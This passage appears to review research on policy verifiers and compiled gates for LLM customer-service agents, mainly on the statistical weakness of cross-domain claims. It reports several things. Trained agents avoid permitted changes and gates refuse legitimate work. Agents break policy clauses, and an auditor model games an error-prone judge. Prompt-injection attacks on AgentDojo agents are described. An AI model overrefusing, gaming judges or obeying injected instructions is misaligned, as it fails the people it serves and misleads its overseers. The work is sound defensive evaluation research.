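PASS^4 rose from 0.596 to 0.605 in retail and from 0.193 to 0.202 in telecom. Each gain is one task out of 114, compared with six out of 50 in airline. A one-task difference could easily arise by chance, even if the verifier had no effect, because a single failed trial can change a task's score.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the verifier transfers across different mixes of tasks without sacrificing successful actions. The claim about successful actions has some support, since the agent completed 63 of the 107 retail action tasks with the full verifier and 62 without it, and 14 of the 26 in telecom either way. But a verifier that changed almost nothing would produce similar results. In telecom, the verifier raised the number of completed refusal tasks only from 8 to 9 of 88 (the labels of these tasks are disputed), and PolicyGuide,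 which also guides the agent between changes, did far better there.

The middle row of the table matters more to an operator with a new policy, because a verifier that needs only the policy text is the easiest to move to a new domain. This verifier gained one task in airline but lost six in retail and five in telecom. Most of the losses were in action tasks, of which the agent completed 55 instead of 62 in retail and 11 instead of 14 in telecom. Adding the checklist, probably together with a more lenient rule for unmet items, recovered these losses and one more task. The checklist, which Kang and colleagues had to rebuild for each domain, thus turned a slightly harmful verifier into a roughly neutral one.

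Rebuilding a checklist also introduces new errors. The researchers audited the airline checklist and found that it omitted the rule that the cabin can't change once the customer has flown part of the trip, and that it listed three free bags for some passengers who get four under the policy. The language model that reviewed the checklist had missed both errors. The audit covered only the airline checklist, so an operator in another domain would have to audit its own checklist.

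### Compiling a policy into a gate

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built a compiler that turns a written policy into a gate, a set of rules that allows or refuses each tool call without consulting a language model. The compiler works as follows:

1. Software splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model, the open gemma-4-26B, proposes rules for each clause, and repeats this five times. It has to choose each rule's condition from a list that people wrote in advance, such as "the cabin is basic economy".
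3. Software compares each proposal with the agent's tools, and repairs or rejects rules that can't work. It then keeps the rules that a majority of the five runs produced.
4. The gate loads the remaining rules. At runtime it takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, never from the agent's own claims.

In the airline domain, 79 proposals became 10 rules, and in retail, 53 became 5. Many of the others were duplicates, but 29 of the airline proposals and 7 of the retail ones had a structural fault. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two look-up tools that perform it, so no retail conversation could have got past that rule.

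The airline domain has no authentication tools, so the same condition causes a different fault there by creating a rule that nothing can satisfy. Yu and colleagues tested this kind of difference with an ablation in both domains. They kept the set of proposals fixed within each domain (69 for airline, 46 for retail) and removed one check at a time. The table shows how many of the resulting rules could never work.

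| Check removed | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Does a rule block the tool that would satisfy it? | 0 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Does the tool accept the argument that the rule reads? | 3 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
| Can any tool in the domain satisfy the rule? | 1 of 9 | 0 of 4 |
| All checks | 8 of 14 | 3 of 5 |

A developer who ran this ablation only on the airline policy would have concluded that the first check does nothing and might have deleted it. That deletion would have locked out every customer in the next domain. Testing both domains took very little time and compute, because the checks run in milliseconds without a language model.

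### Violations in airline and retail

Yu and colleagues ran gemma-4-26B as the agent, with and without the gate, five times on each airline task and four times on each retail task. To count violations, they wrote a separate set of rules by hand, 16 for airline and 11 for retail. Their checker replays each recorded conversation and counts the executed changes that break one of these rules. Using the gate's own compiled rules would have almost guaranteed a low count for the runs with the gate, because the gate refuses every call that those rules forbid.

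| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed changes | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Other changes | 119 | 113 | 423 | 542 |
| Average task success | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

With the gate, the violation rate fell 26-fold in the airline domain and 4.5-fold in the retail domain. These ratios depend partly on how strictly one reads the confirmation clause. The checker requires a new "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, the rates without the gate drop to 36.8% in airline and 13.6% in retail, and the reductions are 14-fold and 2.6-fold.

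In airline the agent also executed only a third as many changes, but the number without a violation hardly moved, as the fourth row (calculated from the published counts) shows. The gate therefore seems to have mostly prevented violations rather than stopped the agent from acting in general. In retail the number of changes without a violation rose by 119, probably because the agent often asked for confirmation after a refusal and then made the same change properly.

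The rise in airline task success is harder to interpret because nearly half of the airline tasks require a refusal, so an agent that never changes anything can do quite well. Kang and colleagues' GPT 5.4 agent completed 47.5% of its airline trials with the verifier that blocked every change. With the NOMOS gate, gemma-4-26B completed 47.6%, and Llama-3.3-70B, which made only 28 changes in 250 runs, completed 46.8%. A dialogue verifier that Yu and colleagues reimplemented for comparison reached 47.2%.

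The agents differ, so this may be a coincidence, and gemma-4-26B certainly completed some changes. But a gate that refused everything might have produced much the same average. Yu and colleagues respond to the objection by counting the runs that succeed without a violation, which doesn't rule this out, because an agent that changes nothing also commits no violation. Running the agent with a constant "violation" verdict would show whether such a gate produces a similar average.

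Retail provides better evidence that the gate is selective. It has very few refusal tasks, so a gate that blocked everything would make the agent fail nearly every task. With the NOMOS gate, success fell by only 2.2 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance.

### The violations that remained

Most of the remaining violations come from clauses that the compiler missed. All three airline violations concern baggage charges. In retail, 26 of the 40 violations break three clauses that have no compiled rule. These clauses cover where refunds may go, exchanging an item for itself, and looking up an order before changing it. Another 13 occurred because the confirmation rule did not cover the tool for changing a customer's address. The last is an exception that the live gate allowed but the compiled rules refuse on replay.

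These gaps are visible only because the checker has a rule for each of the clauses, and two of those rules were added late. Yu and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge a sample of 80 calls per domain, and it disagreed with the checker about half the time. Of the 77 disagreements, they attributed 30 to plain mistakes by the model and 43 to differences of interpretation, mostly about confirmation. Three were violations that the checker had missed, all in retail. After they added rules for the two clauses violated, the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%.

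Adding two rules to the checker doubled the gate's measured failure rate, although the gate itself had not changed. When Claude checked the calls against the full policy, it also flagged 14 under clauses that the checker still lacks. The published rates are best read as measures of compliance with 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses.

The checker can also make the same mistakes as the gate. The airline policy forbids changing the flights of a basic economy booking but permits changing its cabin. The same tool makes both changes, and the compiled and hand-written rules both cover it, so both treat a cabin upgrade as a violation. On recorded airline runs, all 228 of the gate's refusals counted as correct under the hand-written rules, but the researchers found at least four false refusals by checking individual calls against the policy.

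### Four more domains under attack

Yu and colleagues also tested the gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on an agent that does office and household tasks. It has four suites (banking, Slack, travel and workspace) but no written policies, so they wrote a one-page security policy for each suite. The table shows results for gemma-4-26B. The last two columns give the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when it was not under attack.

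| Suite | Attacks succeeding, no gate | With gate | Tasks completed, no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The method works about equally well against attacks in every domain tested, but it lowers the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes by 5 to 76 percentage points, depending on the domain. The largest drop was in Slack, where the agent went from completing 19 of 21 tasks to 3, which would make it useless to most companies.

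The cause is a rule, present in some form in all four suites, that the agent may act only on a recipient, channel, file or other target that the user has named. (Banking also allows payments to anyone in the transaction history.) This stops most injected instructions, because the attacker's address doesn't appear in the user's request. It also stops legitimate work in which the agent has to find the target by reading. One banking user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the account number appears only in the bill, so the gate refuses the payment. Yu and colleagues attribute the differences in how much legitimate work is blocked mainly to how often a suite's ordinary tasks require the agent to find the target this way. An operator can estimate that frequency from a sample of requests before building anything.

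Moving from banking to the other suites required more than a new policy. The hand-written conditions for banking could not express rules about web links or message contents, and 18.1% of attacks on the Slack agent succeeded when it used them. Adding two conditions lowered this only to 14.3%. One of the compiled rules checked an argument called "recipient", which the Slack tools it covered don't have, so it never blocked anything.

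A further automatic check found the dead rule and replaced its condition with a broader one. The remaining attacks then failed, but the agent completed only 3 ordinary tasks, down from 12. The researchers wrote the policies, the extra conditions and the check with these suites in mind, so the results show what the method can do after somebody has adapted it to a domain. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a domain that nobody has examined.

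### An agent trained on the gate's verdicts

Yu (2026), who is also first author on the NOMOS paper, used the same AgentDojo gates in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* to train an agent, Qwen3-8B, to avoid forbidden calls. The agent attempts each training task several times, and the gates then check every recorded call. The training teaches the agent to prefer successful runs without a violation over runs with one, which are cut off just after the forbidden call.

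On held-out banking, travel and workspace tasks, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, with the gate switched off during the test. Yu also ran an ablation on the choice of bad examples. The share was 31.9% when the bad examples were failed runs without a violation, and 20.2% when they were failed runs chosen regardless of violations, about half of which had one. The gate's verdicts therefore seem to account for much of the improvement.

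For the cross-domain test, Yu trained the agent only on banking and travel and tested it on workspace. Violations fell from 34.8% of runs to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% for an agent also trained on workspace. The training appears to transfer strongly, though how strongly depends on what the suites have in common.

The four workspace rules use three conditions. Two of those conditions also appear in the travel domain, as do two of the tools that the rules cover. Yu reports this overlap and breaks the results down by tool, which makes a proper audit possible. The table shows the overlap beside the results.

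| Workspace tool | Condition for using it | Overlap with the training suites | Runs with a violation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | User named the recipient; no link the user never gave | Tool and first condition | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Create calendar event | User named the title and participants | Tool and condition, but never together | 22.6% | 8.3% |
| Delete email | User asked for some change | Condition only | 2.6% | 0.0% |
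| Delete file | User named the file | Condition only | 3.9% | 8.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came on the two shared tools. On the two deletion tools, violations rose from about ten runs to about thirteen, even though their conditions had appeared in training with other tools. The agent seems to have learned more about being careful with email and calendars than about respecting what the user named. Yu claims measurable transfer but not a general grasp of policies, and the results roughly support that.

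The same audit would be useful for any claim about an unseen domain. It requires listing the tools and conditions in each domain, recording who wrote the policies and test cases, and reporting results separately for shared and new items. If only the shared items improve, the gain comes from what the domains have in common. Here the same researchers wrote the policies for all three suites, and Yu acknowledges that the test holds out the workspace training data but not the verifier's design.

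In this experiment the agent transfers to a new domain but the verifier does not, since Workspace had its own compiled gate to check runs throughout. A company that trained its agent this way would still have to compile rules for each new domain, although the gate would intervene less often. In the tests with all three suites, the gate intervened in 8.8% of the trained agent's runs, compared with 39.2% before training.

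Some of the agent's caution was also avoidance of action. After training on all three suites, it stopped creating calendar events in the travel suite, and its success on travel tasks that require a change fell from 64.3% to zero. In τ²-bench's airline domain, a version trained with a similar method made no changes in 60 runs. It still completed 31.7% of the tasks, while the untrained model completed 21.7%, which again shows that an agent can score well in that domain without making changes.

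### Looking for violations in a flight-booking agent

An operator with a new policy also needs to find out which clauses the agent breaks. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the auditor, to do this by playing a customer. Their test environment, SkyAssist, has a flight-booking agent with eight tools and 20 policy clauses of four types, including privacy. The auditor sees only the conversation. During training, it earns a reward when the agent breaks a clause, and a larger one if the auditor has not triggered that clause before.

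The best trained auditors exposed violations of 12 of the 20 clauses, while an untrained model more than seven times as large exposed violations of 7. The table shows how hard it was to expose violations of the 15 clauses that Mishra and colleagues classify by difficulty.

| Type | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Mention premium options; suggest a round trip | Quote prices in US dollars only | Restricted destinations; disclose fare terms when booking |
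| Safety | Obtain confirmation before a change | Safe defaults; handle errors properly | |
| Privacy | | Internal pricing; details of the tools; passengers' data | |
| Operational | | | Passenger limit; advance booking; connection times; cancelled flights |

The agent appears better at following operational rules than privacy rules mainly because it had fewer chances to break the operational ones. It can leak internal pricing in any reply, but it can exceed the passenger limit only by making a booking, which it rarely did. In 50 test conversations with one auditor, it searched for flights 461 times, held a seat 6 times and booked 3 times. In one conversation the auditor kept asking for eight seats, but the agent never called the booking tool, so it could not break the limit. The missing violations are therefore very weak evidence of compliance. A simulated customer who cooperated and completed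 bookings exposed violations of 12 clauses too.

The "easy" column also needs a correction. During training, a language model judged four of the clauses: premium options, round trips, confirmation and internal pricing. Mishra and colleagues later had two people label 208 of its verdicts, and the model agreed with them on only 39.6%. When it reported a violation, it was right 65% of the time about premium options, 18% about internal pricing, 12% about round trips and never about confirmation. One auditor learned to exploit the model's errors. Its apparent confirmation violations rose from 133 to 302 during training, but none of them were violations under exact rules. Re-scoring every clause with exact rules lowered the best result from 12 clauses to 11.

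The same model judged all four clauses, which belong to one policy in one domain. If its accuracy can vary this much within a single policy, a good score in the airline domain is little reason to trust it in finance.

Mishra and colleagues then applied the method to τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They kept the same training procedure and reward but had to write ten new clauses from the benchmark's policy and a verifier for each, eight with exact rules and two with rougher ones. Training raised the number of clauses exposed from 2 to 3 of the ten, and the number of violations from 13 to 29 in 50 conversations. The auditor became more productive, but it exposed only one more clause, so there is little evidence so far that it finds a broader range of failures outside SkyAssist.

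One baseline shows how much it helps to know the particular policy. A fixed set of scripted conversations exposed one of SkyAssist's 20 clauses. When the same approach also used an expert's notes on what triggers each clause, it exposed 11, as many as the trained auditor did. Those notes would not help under another policy.

### Costs that return with each domain

People have to prepare the rules each time, even when a language model does part of the work. Yu and colleagues spent $1.02 compiling the airline policy with a commercial model, but the compiler can choose only from conditions that people have already defined. The three τ²-bench domains needed 34 of these conditions, each with code to evaluate it. ToolGuard starts from a human-curated mapping of clauses to tools.

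Conditions about what a customer said are especially hard to reuse. According to Kang and colleagues, PCAS, a system that translates policies into a logic language called Datalog, handles these conditions in its airline policy by searching messages for words from hand-tuned lists. This description comes from a competitor, but the NOMOS gate had the same problem. It decided whether a user had asked for a change by looking for verbs such as "update" and "pay". In the travel suite, it blocked a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" was not among its verbs. A language model reading the conversation would be much less likely to make this mistake, but every check would require a model call.

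Gaps in coverage appear here too, and they differ between policies. The NOMOS compiler found candidate rules in six of the eight sections in the airline policy and eight of the twelve in the retail policy. Some of the other sections may contain nothing that a gate could enforce, but a person has to read them to find out.

Blocking legitimate work is perhaps the hardest drawback to predict, because a rule can closely resemble the policy clause it came from and still forbid the wrong thing. τ²-bench's telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before asking the customer to pay it. While Yu and colleagues were developing NOMOS, their compiler produced a rule that banned requesting payment while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should request it. The rule passed every structural check. They caught the error by replaying the rules over runs recorded without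 a gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful runs.

Such a replay takes little compute, but it needs recordings from the new domain and a threshold for what counts as suspicious. Yu and colleagues set their threshold at 90% with the telecom case in mind. In the airline domain, the gate would have refused 5 of the 6 bookings in successful runs (83%), so the screen raised no flag, though it would have with one more refusal. Most refusals of this kind concerned a second change after a single "yes", which the agent can fix by asking again. The screen also raised no flag for the basic economy rule that blocks permitted cabin upgrades. An operator who relied on the threshold alone would have deployed that rule, so it is worth reading a sample of the refusals in every new domain, even if the refusal rate is low.

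## Errors that come with very small policy sets

Most of the cross-domain results above come from eight or fewer domains. Policies are scarce partly because few benchmarks have one. In the review by Hong and colleagues, 25 of the 80 agent benchmarks concern a particular domain. Five of those 25 have checkable rules that apply to every task, and four of the five are about customer service. The other 20 were counted as having no such rules, including three that were too unclear to classify and one whose rules each apply to a single task.

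Writing the missing policies is laborious. Hong and colleagues planned to derive a policy for each of the other 20 benchmarks from its test data, but the tasks often conflicted. In one task from a sales benchmark, the agent must refuse to say whether recent discussions qualify a sales lead, because the answer would breach privacy. In another task from the same benchmark, it must answer almost the same question, so no single rule fits both labels.

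In one study, language models wrote a policy for a medical-records assistant. One method produced 50 requirements. A hazard analysis produced another 5,138 candidates, which were sampled and merged into 38. Of the resulting 88 requirements, 31 were out of scope, for example because they only stated a fact or assumed tools that the assistant doesn't have.

### The policy as the unit

Suppose a verifier judges 1,000 cases, 100 under each of ten policies. The cases count as 1,000 observations for a company that will only ever use those ten policies, but as something closer to ten for a company that wants to know how the verifier will do under an eleventh.

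Krishnamachari calls confusing these two numbers pseudoreplication. In his example, a student simulates a million data packets in one run of one network and reports a sample size of one million, despite having observed only one network. Krishnamachari advises counting at the level where conditions are independently redrawn. For a claim about new policies, the sample size is therefore the number of policies.

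The value of the extra cases depends on r, the correlation between the results of two cases under the same policy. If r is 0, the verifier's failure on one banking case doesn't help predict its result on the next. If r is 1, the verifier gets either every case under a policy right or every case wrong. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise average. It can be derived in four steps, assuming k policies with m cases each, so n = km cases in total.

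1. Let each result have variance σ². Two results under the same policy then have covariance rσ², and two under different policies have none.
2. The sum of the m results under one policy has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ², which equals mσ²(1 + (m − 1)r).
3. Adding up k policies and dividing by n gives the overall average a variance of (σ²/n)(1 + (m − 1)r).
4. The average of N independent results would have variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives N = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

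With 10 policies of 100 cases each and r = 0.2, N is 1,000 / 20.8, or about 48. As m grows, N approaches k / r, which is 10 / 0.2 = 50 here, so adding more cases to these policies cannot raise N above 50.

| Policies | Cases per policy | Total cases | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 36 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |

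If the verifier is right 80% of the time, treating the 1,000 cases as independent gives a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. The margin for new policies is about 13 points.

An r of 0.2 is not extreme. At 80% accuracy, it means that the verifier's true accuracy has a standard deviation of about 18 points across policies. The GPT 5.4 agent without a verifier averaged 64% in τ²-bench's airline domain, 80% in retail and 38% in telecom. These averages correspond to an r of roughly 0.2, although three domains are far too few to estimate it well. PolicyGuard-4B's accuracy hardly varied across its websites, so its r was close to zero. In the Poly-Guard benchmark, Llama Guard 4's F1 ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across five areas.

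### Three policies and a very small p-value

Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide, their workflow graph and tracker, with an unguided agent in all three domains of τ²-bench. Only the guided agent succeeded in all four trials on 77 tasks, while only the unguided agent did so on 19 (pooled McNemar test, p < 10⁻⁸).

PolicyGuide's gains were 16.0 percentage points in airline, 1.8 in retail and 42.1 in telecom, which supplied 48 of the 58 net successes. These results are very strong evidence that PolicyGuide helps on similar tasks under these three policies, but much weaker evidence that it would help under a fourth. When each domain counts as one observation, the average gain is 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −31 to +71.

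A confidence interval for the average gain across three policies is wide because the spread between policies has to be estimated from only three numbers. To account for this, a 95% interval based on Student's t distribution uses a larger multiplier than the 1.96 of a normal interval. The multiplier is 2.26 for ten policies, 2.57 for six and 4.30 for three. This method assumes that the gains follow a bell curve, which nobody can check with three values.

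A two-sided sign test counts how many policies improve when a component is added. If the component had no effect, each policy would be equally likely to improve or get worse, so all k policies would change in the same direction with probability 2 / 2ᵏ. This is 0.25 for three policies, 0.063 for five, and 0.031 for six. A study with five policies therefore can't reach the usual 5% significance level in this test, even if the component helps under all five.

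Leave-one-domain-out results need even more caution because the folds are not independent. With five domains, any two of the trained models share three of their four training domains. An unusual domain also affects every fold, once as the test set and four times as training data. The spread between the five scores can therefore understate how much the result would change with five new domains.

### Exact intervals for small counts

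Small task counts also make results unreliable within a single policy. τ²-bench's retail domain has only seven refusal tasks. The GPT 5.4 agent completed six of them in all four trials without a verifier, six with the full PolicyGuard dialogue verifier, and all seven with the version that lacked the checklist. In the airline domain, it completed all 24 refusal tasks with the full verifier.

| Tasks completed | Exact 95% interval | Normal approximation |
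|---|---|---|
| 6 of 7 | 0.42 to 1.00 | 0.60 to 1.12 |
| 7 of 7 | 0.59 to 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| 24 of 24 | 0.86 to 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is calculated directly from the probabilities of success and failure. Its lower end is the success rate at which a result at least this good would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 7 of 7, solving p⁷ = 0.025 gives 0.59. For 24 of 24, solving p²⁴ = 0.025 gives 0.86. An agent that fails one refusal task in eight could quite plausibly have a perfect airline record.

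The normal approximation calculates a confidence interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the observed success rate. With 6 successes in 7 tasks, the interval's upper limit is above 100%. With 7 of 7, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width, implying complete certainty after seven tasks. The bootstrap, which Krishnamachari recommends for awkward data, also gives a zero-width interval for a perfect score, because resampling seven successes can only produce seven successes.

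Kang and colleagues use the Wilson interval for their verifier's recall. This interval avoids both faults but is usually narrower than the exact one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the verifier caught 3 of 4 violations, for which they report an interval of 0.30 to 0.95. The exact interval is 0.19 to 0.99. They also cite the rise from six to seven retail refusals as support for giving the verifier the policy text, but a difference of one task could easily be due to chance.

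It takes many cases to show that a failure rate is very low. An agent would have to complete 368 refusal tasks without a failure to put the lower end of the exact interval for its success rate at 99%. All of these intervals also depend on the assumption that the tasks are a random sample, but benchmark authors choose the tasks.

### What repeated trials add

Running each task several times averages out the randomness of the model and the simulated customer. It provides no new tasks and no new policies. If the standard deviation is 15 points between policies, 35 between tasks within a policy and 30 between trials of the same task, the variance of the average score is

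0.15² / k + 0.35² / (km) + 0.30² / (kmt)

where t is the number of trials per task. These standard deviations are invented but plausible for an agent that succeeds a little over 60% of the time.

| Policies | Tasks per policy | Trials per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 1 | 180 | 7.0 points |
| 6 | 30 | 4 | 720 | 6.7 points |
| 6 | 120 | 1 | 720 | 6.4 points |
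| 24 | 30 | 1 | 720 | 3.5 points |

Running four trials instead of one reduces the standard error by only 0.3 points. Researchers repeat trials partly because adding a trial takes far less work than adding a policy, and partly because PASS^4 can't be measured without repeated trials.

Adding trials after seeing the results is another source of error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest gain in PASS^4 among the three larger agents, so Kang and colleagues ran four more trials for that agent, with and without the verifier. Over all eight trials, the verifier raised average success by 4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.5. The researchers state that they chose this measure in advance, which helps. But testing once, doubling the data and testing again can raise the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 8%. The interval is also for average success, while the other agents' intervals are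 for PASS^4, so readers can't compare them directly.

### Several comparisons in one table

An ablation table usually contains many comparisons. If none of ten components has an effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Holm's method corrects for this. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the researcher raises it to match. The table shows the method applied to an invented ablation of five inputs to a verifier, with exact McNemar tests.

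| Input removed | Tasks only the full version passes | Tasks only the reduced version passes | p-value | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 12 | 1 | 0.003 | 5 | 0.017 |
| Checklist | 9 | 1 | 0.021 | 4 | 0.086 |
| Look-up results | 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 3 | 0.094 |
| Policy text | 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 2 | 0.094 |
| Tool descriptions | 5 | 3 | 0.727 | 1 | 0.727 |

Four inputs seem to matter before the correction, but only one does afterwards. The other three may still be useful, though the experiment is too small to establish this, and deleting them on this evidence would be a mistake.

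Some published results remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Kang and colleagues report six pooled comparisons of the dialogue verifier, three with no verifier and three with ToolGuard, on all airline tasks, the refusal tasks alone and the action tasks alone. Five of the six have exact p-values between 0.0001 and 0.008, and Holm's method raises the largest of these five only to 0.022. The method doesn't account for the three agents having been tested on the same 50 tasks.

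The correction also works only if the researcher counts every comparison. PolicyGuide's ablation table compares the full system with three alternatives in three domains, on all tasks and on two subsets, which makes 27 comparisons, not counting the choice between PASS^1 and PASS^4. Krishnamachari advises choosing one primary measure before the experiment and reporting the others whether or not they are favourable. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş report all of their more than thirty runs of BARBICAN so that readers can see how many chances they had to find a striking result.

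### Test policies that influenced the system

More policies don't help if the developers have already used them to improve the system. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on 50 test tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 70%. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 80% on average, and the team will report an improvement of about ten points that doesn't exist. The exaggeration is smaller if the prompts tend to fail on the same tasks.

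Corrections to a prompt can have a similar effect. The dialogue verifier's prompt includes an instruction to apply the one-tool-call-per-turn rule only to the current turn, and the retail scores that Kang and colleagues published come from a run with this correction. The correction is sensible, but if retail failures prompted it, the retail policy is no longer unseen for this verifier, and the published scores are probably a little higher than they would be on a new policy.

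An error is harder to notice when one model writes the rules, builds the guardrail from them and labels the test cases, because the guardrail can score well by repeating that model's misreading of the policy. Holding out some of the data doesn't remove this error, as with the shared patterns in PolicyGuardBench.

PolicyGuide's telecom results include a mild example of a test that couldn't detect the failures it was meant to catch. Kang and colleagues had GPT 5.4 use the telecom policy to write checks for look-ups that an agent must make before a change. The checks found no omissions by any of the three systems tested. Yet the unguided agent broke the required procedure in most of its successful telecom trials, judged by a list that two of the researchers wrote. The model-written checks could not express requirements such as price confirmation or the order of steps on the customer's phone.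 Kang and colleagues recognised this problem and did not count the absence of detected omissions as a good result.

Near-copies also make a test set look larger than it is, and the formula for policies applies to them too. If 100 cases consist of 20 groups of five near-copies and r within a group is 0.8, they give about as much information as 24 independent cases. BARBICAN's test set has this problem, and τ²-bench's telecom tasks may have it to some extent, since they combine a limited number of phone faults. An agent that can't fix one common fault will fail many of the tasks. If near-copies are in both the training and test sets, a model can also pass test cases by remembering similar ones from training.

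### Domains that differ in more than policy

The airline and retail domains also differ in their tools and mix of tasks. Suppose an agent completes 95% of refusal tasks and 45% of action tasks in both domains. It will score 69% in airline, where 24 of the 50 tasks are refusals, and 48% in retail, where 7 of 114 are. Someone who saw only the overall scores would conclude that the agent transfers badly, although its ability is the same in both domains. Reporting the two kinds of task separately prevents this mistake. Weighting them equally does too, but half of the retail score would then depend on seven tasks.

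Differences between the domains' tools can distort a comparison more subtly. By Kang and colleagues' count, a guardrail that reads only the tool call's arguments can check 14 of the 43 airline requirements but none of the 28 retail ones. This is partly because the airline's booking tool receives the whole reservation, including passengers and payment methods, while the retail tools mostly receive identifiers for records stored elsewhere. A guardrail that reads only the arguments would therefore do worse in retail even if the two policies had the same rules.

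Averages can also hide differences within a policy. A verifier that applies 19 clauses perfectly and always fails on the twentieth scores 95% if every clause has the same number of cases. With PolicyGuide, the agent reached the correct outcome in 142 of 160 telecom trials, or 89%. All 18 failures involved transferring the customer to a human. In ten, PolicyGuide directed a transfer although the policy offered a repair, and in eight the agent announced a transfer but never made it. An operator who knew only the average would not know to work on transfers.

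Reporting results by clause would reveal such a pattern, but small counts limit what it can establish. If a verifier fails all ten cases for a clause, the exact interval for its success rate runs from 0 to 0.31, so the clause clearly needs work. If it passes all ten, the interval runs from 0.69 to 1.00, which is little reassurance. Testing 40 clauses also creates 40 comparisons, so a moderately bad result for one clause may be due to chance. Such a result is a reason to write more cases for that clause.

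### Two sets of labels for the same 114 tasks

The PolicyGuide paper labels the 114 telecom tasks differently than the earlier paper on the dialogue verifier does. The table shows how many tasks of each kind the unguided GPT 5.4 agent completed in all four trials.

| | Labels in the dialogue verifier paper | Labels in the PolicyGuide paper |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal tasks | 8 of 88 (9%) | 19 of 43 (44%) |
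| Action tasks | 14 of 26 (54%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| All tasks | 22 of 114 | 22 of 114 |

The agent is much better at acting than at refusing under the first set of labels, but much better at refusing under the second. The dialogue verifier's totals also match, at 23 tasks in both papers, so the papers almost certainly describe the same runs.

At least 69 of the 114 tasks must have changed label between the two labelings, although the number of action tasks rose by only 45. With the dialogue verifier, the agent completed 14 action tasks under the first labels and only 2 under the second, so at least 12 tasks must have moved from action to refusal. For the number of action tasks to rise by 45 overall, at least 57 must have moved from refusal to action.

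Neither paper explains the change. The division into refusals and actions suits telecom poorly because customers make many of the changes themselves, on their own phones. If the first set of labels counted only changes to the company's records, phone repairs would have been labeled as refusals, and a later decision to count them as changes would have relabeled them as actions. The tasks that moved the other way may be ones that end in a transfer to a human, which is a tool call but leaves the customer's request undone. This explanation is a guess. A list of the tasks with both labels would show whether it is right.

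The choice of labels changes the conclusions about the verifier. According to the first paper, the dialogue verifier improved telecom results on refusal tasks while preserving success on action tasks. With the later labels, it added two successes on refusal tasks and lost one on action tasks. Either difference could be due to chance, but a reader concerned about blocked customers would interpret the two results differently.

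The PolicyGuide paper divides the same 40 retail tasks inconsistently, into 4 refusals and 36 actions in one place and 3 refusals and 37 actions in another. PolicyGuide's score on the refusal tasks rose from 0.75 to 1.00, a difference of one task out of four.

Researchers can guard against unstable labels by publishing the labeling rule and every task's label, and by testing whether the result holds when the doubtful cases are labeled differently. Kang and colleagues ran this test for the airline policy. They had classified 67% of its requirements as impossible to check from the call alone, and moving the three most doubtful ones to the other group lowered the figure to 60%. The overall score doesn't depend on the labels, which is a good reason to report it alongside the separate scores.

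### Resampling, pairing and new authors

Researchers often calculate intervals by bootstrapping the tasks, as Kang and colleagues did. To make a claim about new policies, they would have to resample whole policies instead, keeping each policy's tasks together, but this works badly with very few policies. With three domains, one resample in 27 (3.7%) consists of the worst domain three times, and another one in 27 consists of the best domain three times. Both shares exceed the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. For PolicyGuide's gains, this is 1.8 to 42.1 points. The range of three independent values contains the median of the population they came from only 75% of the time, compared with 97% for six values.

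Paired tests are nearly always worthwhile. Comparing two versions on the same tasks removes the effect of differences in task difficulty, so McNemar's test can find a difference with a few dozen tasks. But pairing doesn't remove the variation in a component's effect from one policy to another.

The best protection against shared authorship is to use a policy and test cases written by people who did not help build the system. If they also label the cases, the results will show an error where the developers misread the policy. This is expensive, and outside authors may have habits of their own, so six policies from one outside company are closer to one independent source than to six.

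Generated policies are much easier to produce, and a researcher could make hundreds. The formula for effective sample size then applies to the generator. If one model writes all the policies in a similar style, results will be correlated across them, and adding more will soon stop helping. Generated policies may also differ from real ones in ways that matter. Hong and colleagues found that ordinary code could enforce 82% of the requirements in τ²-bench, 94% in a benchmark for in-car assistants and 60% in the generated medical policy. Medical rules may be harder to put into code than rules about flights, or language models may write vaguer rules than companies do. One generated policy in one domain isn't enough to separate these explanations.

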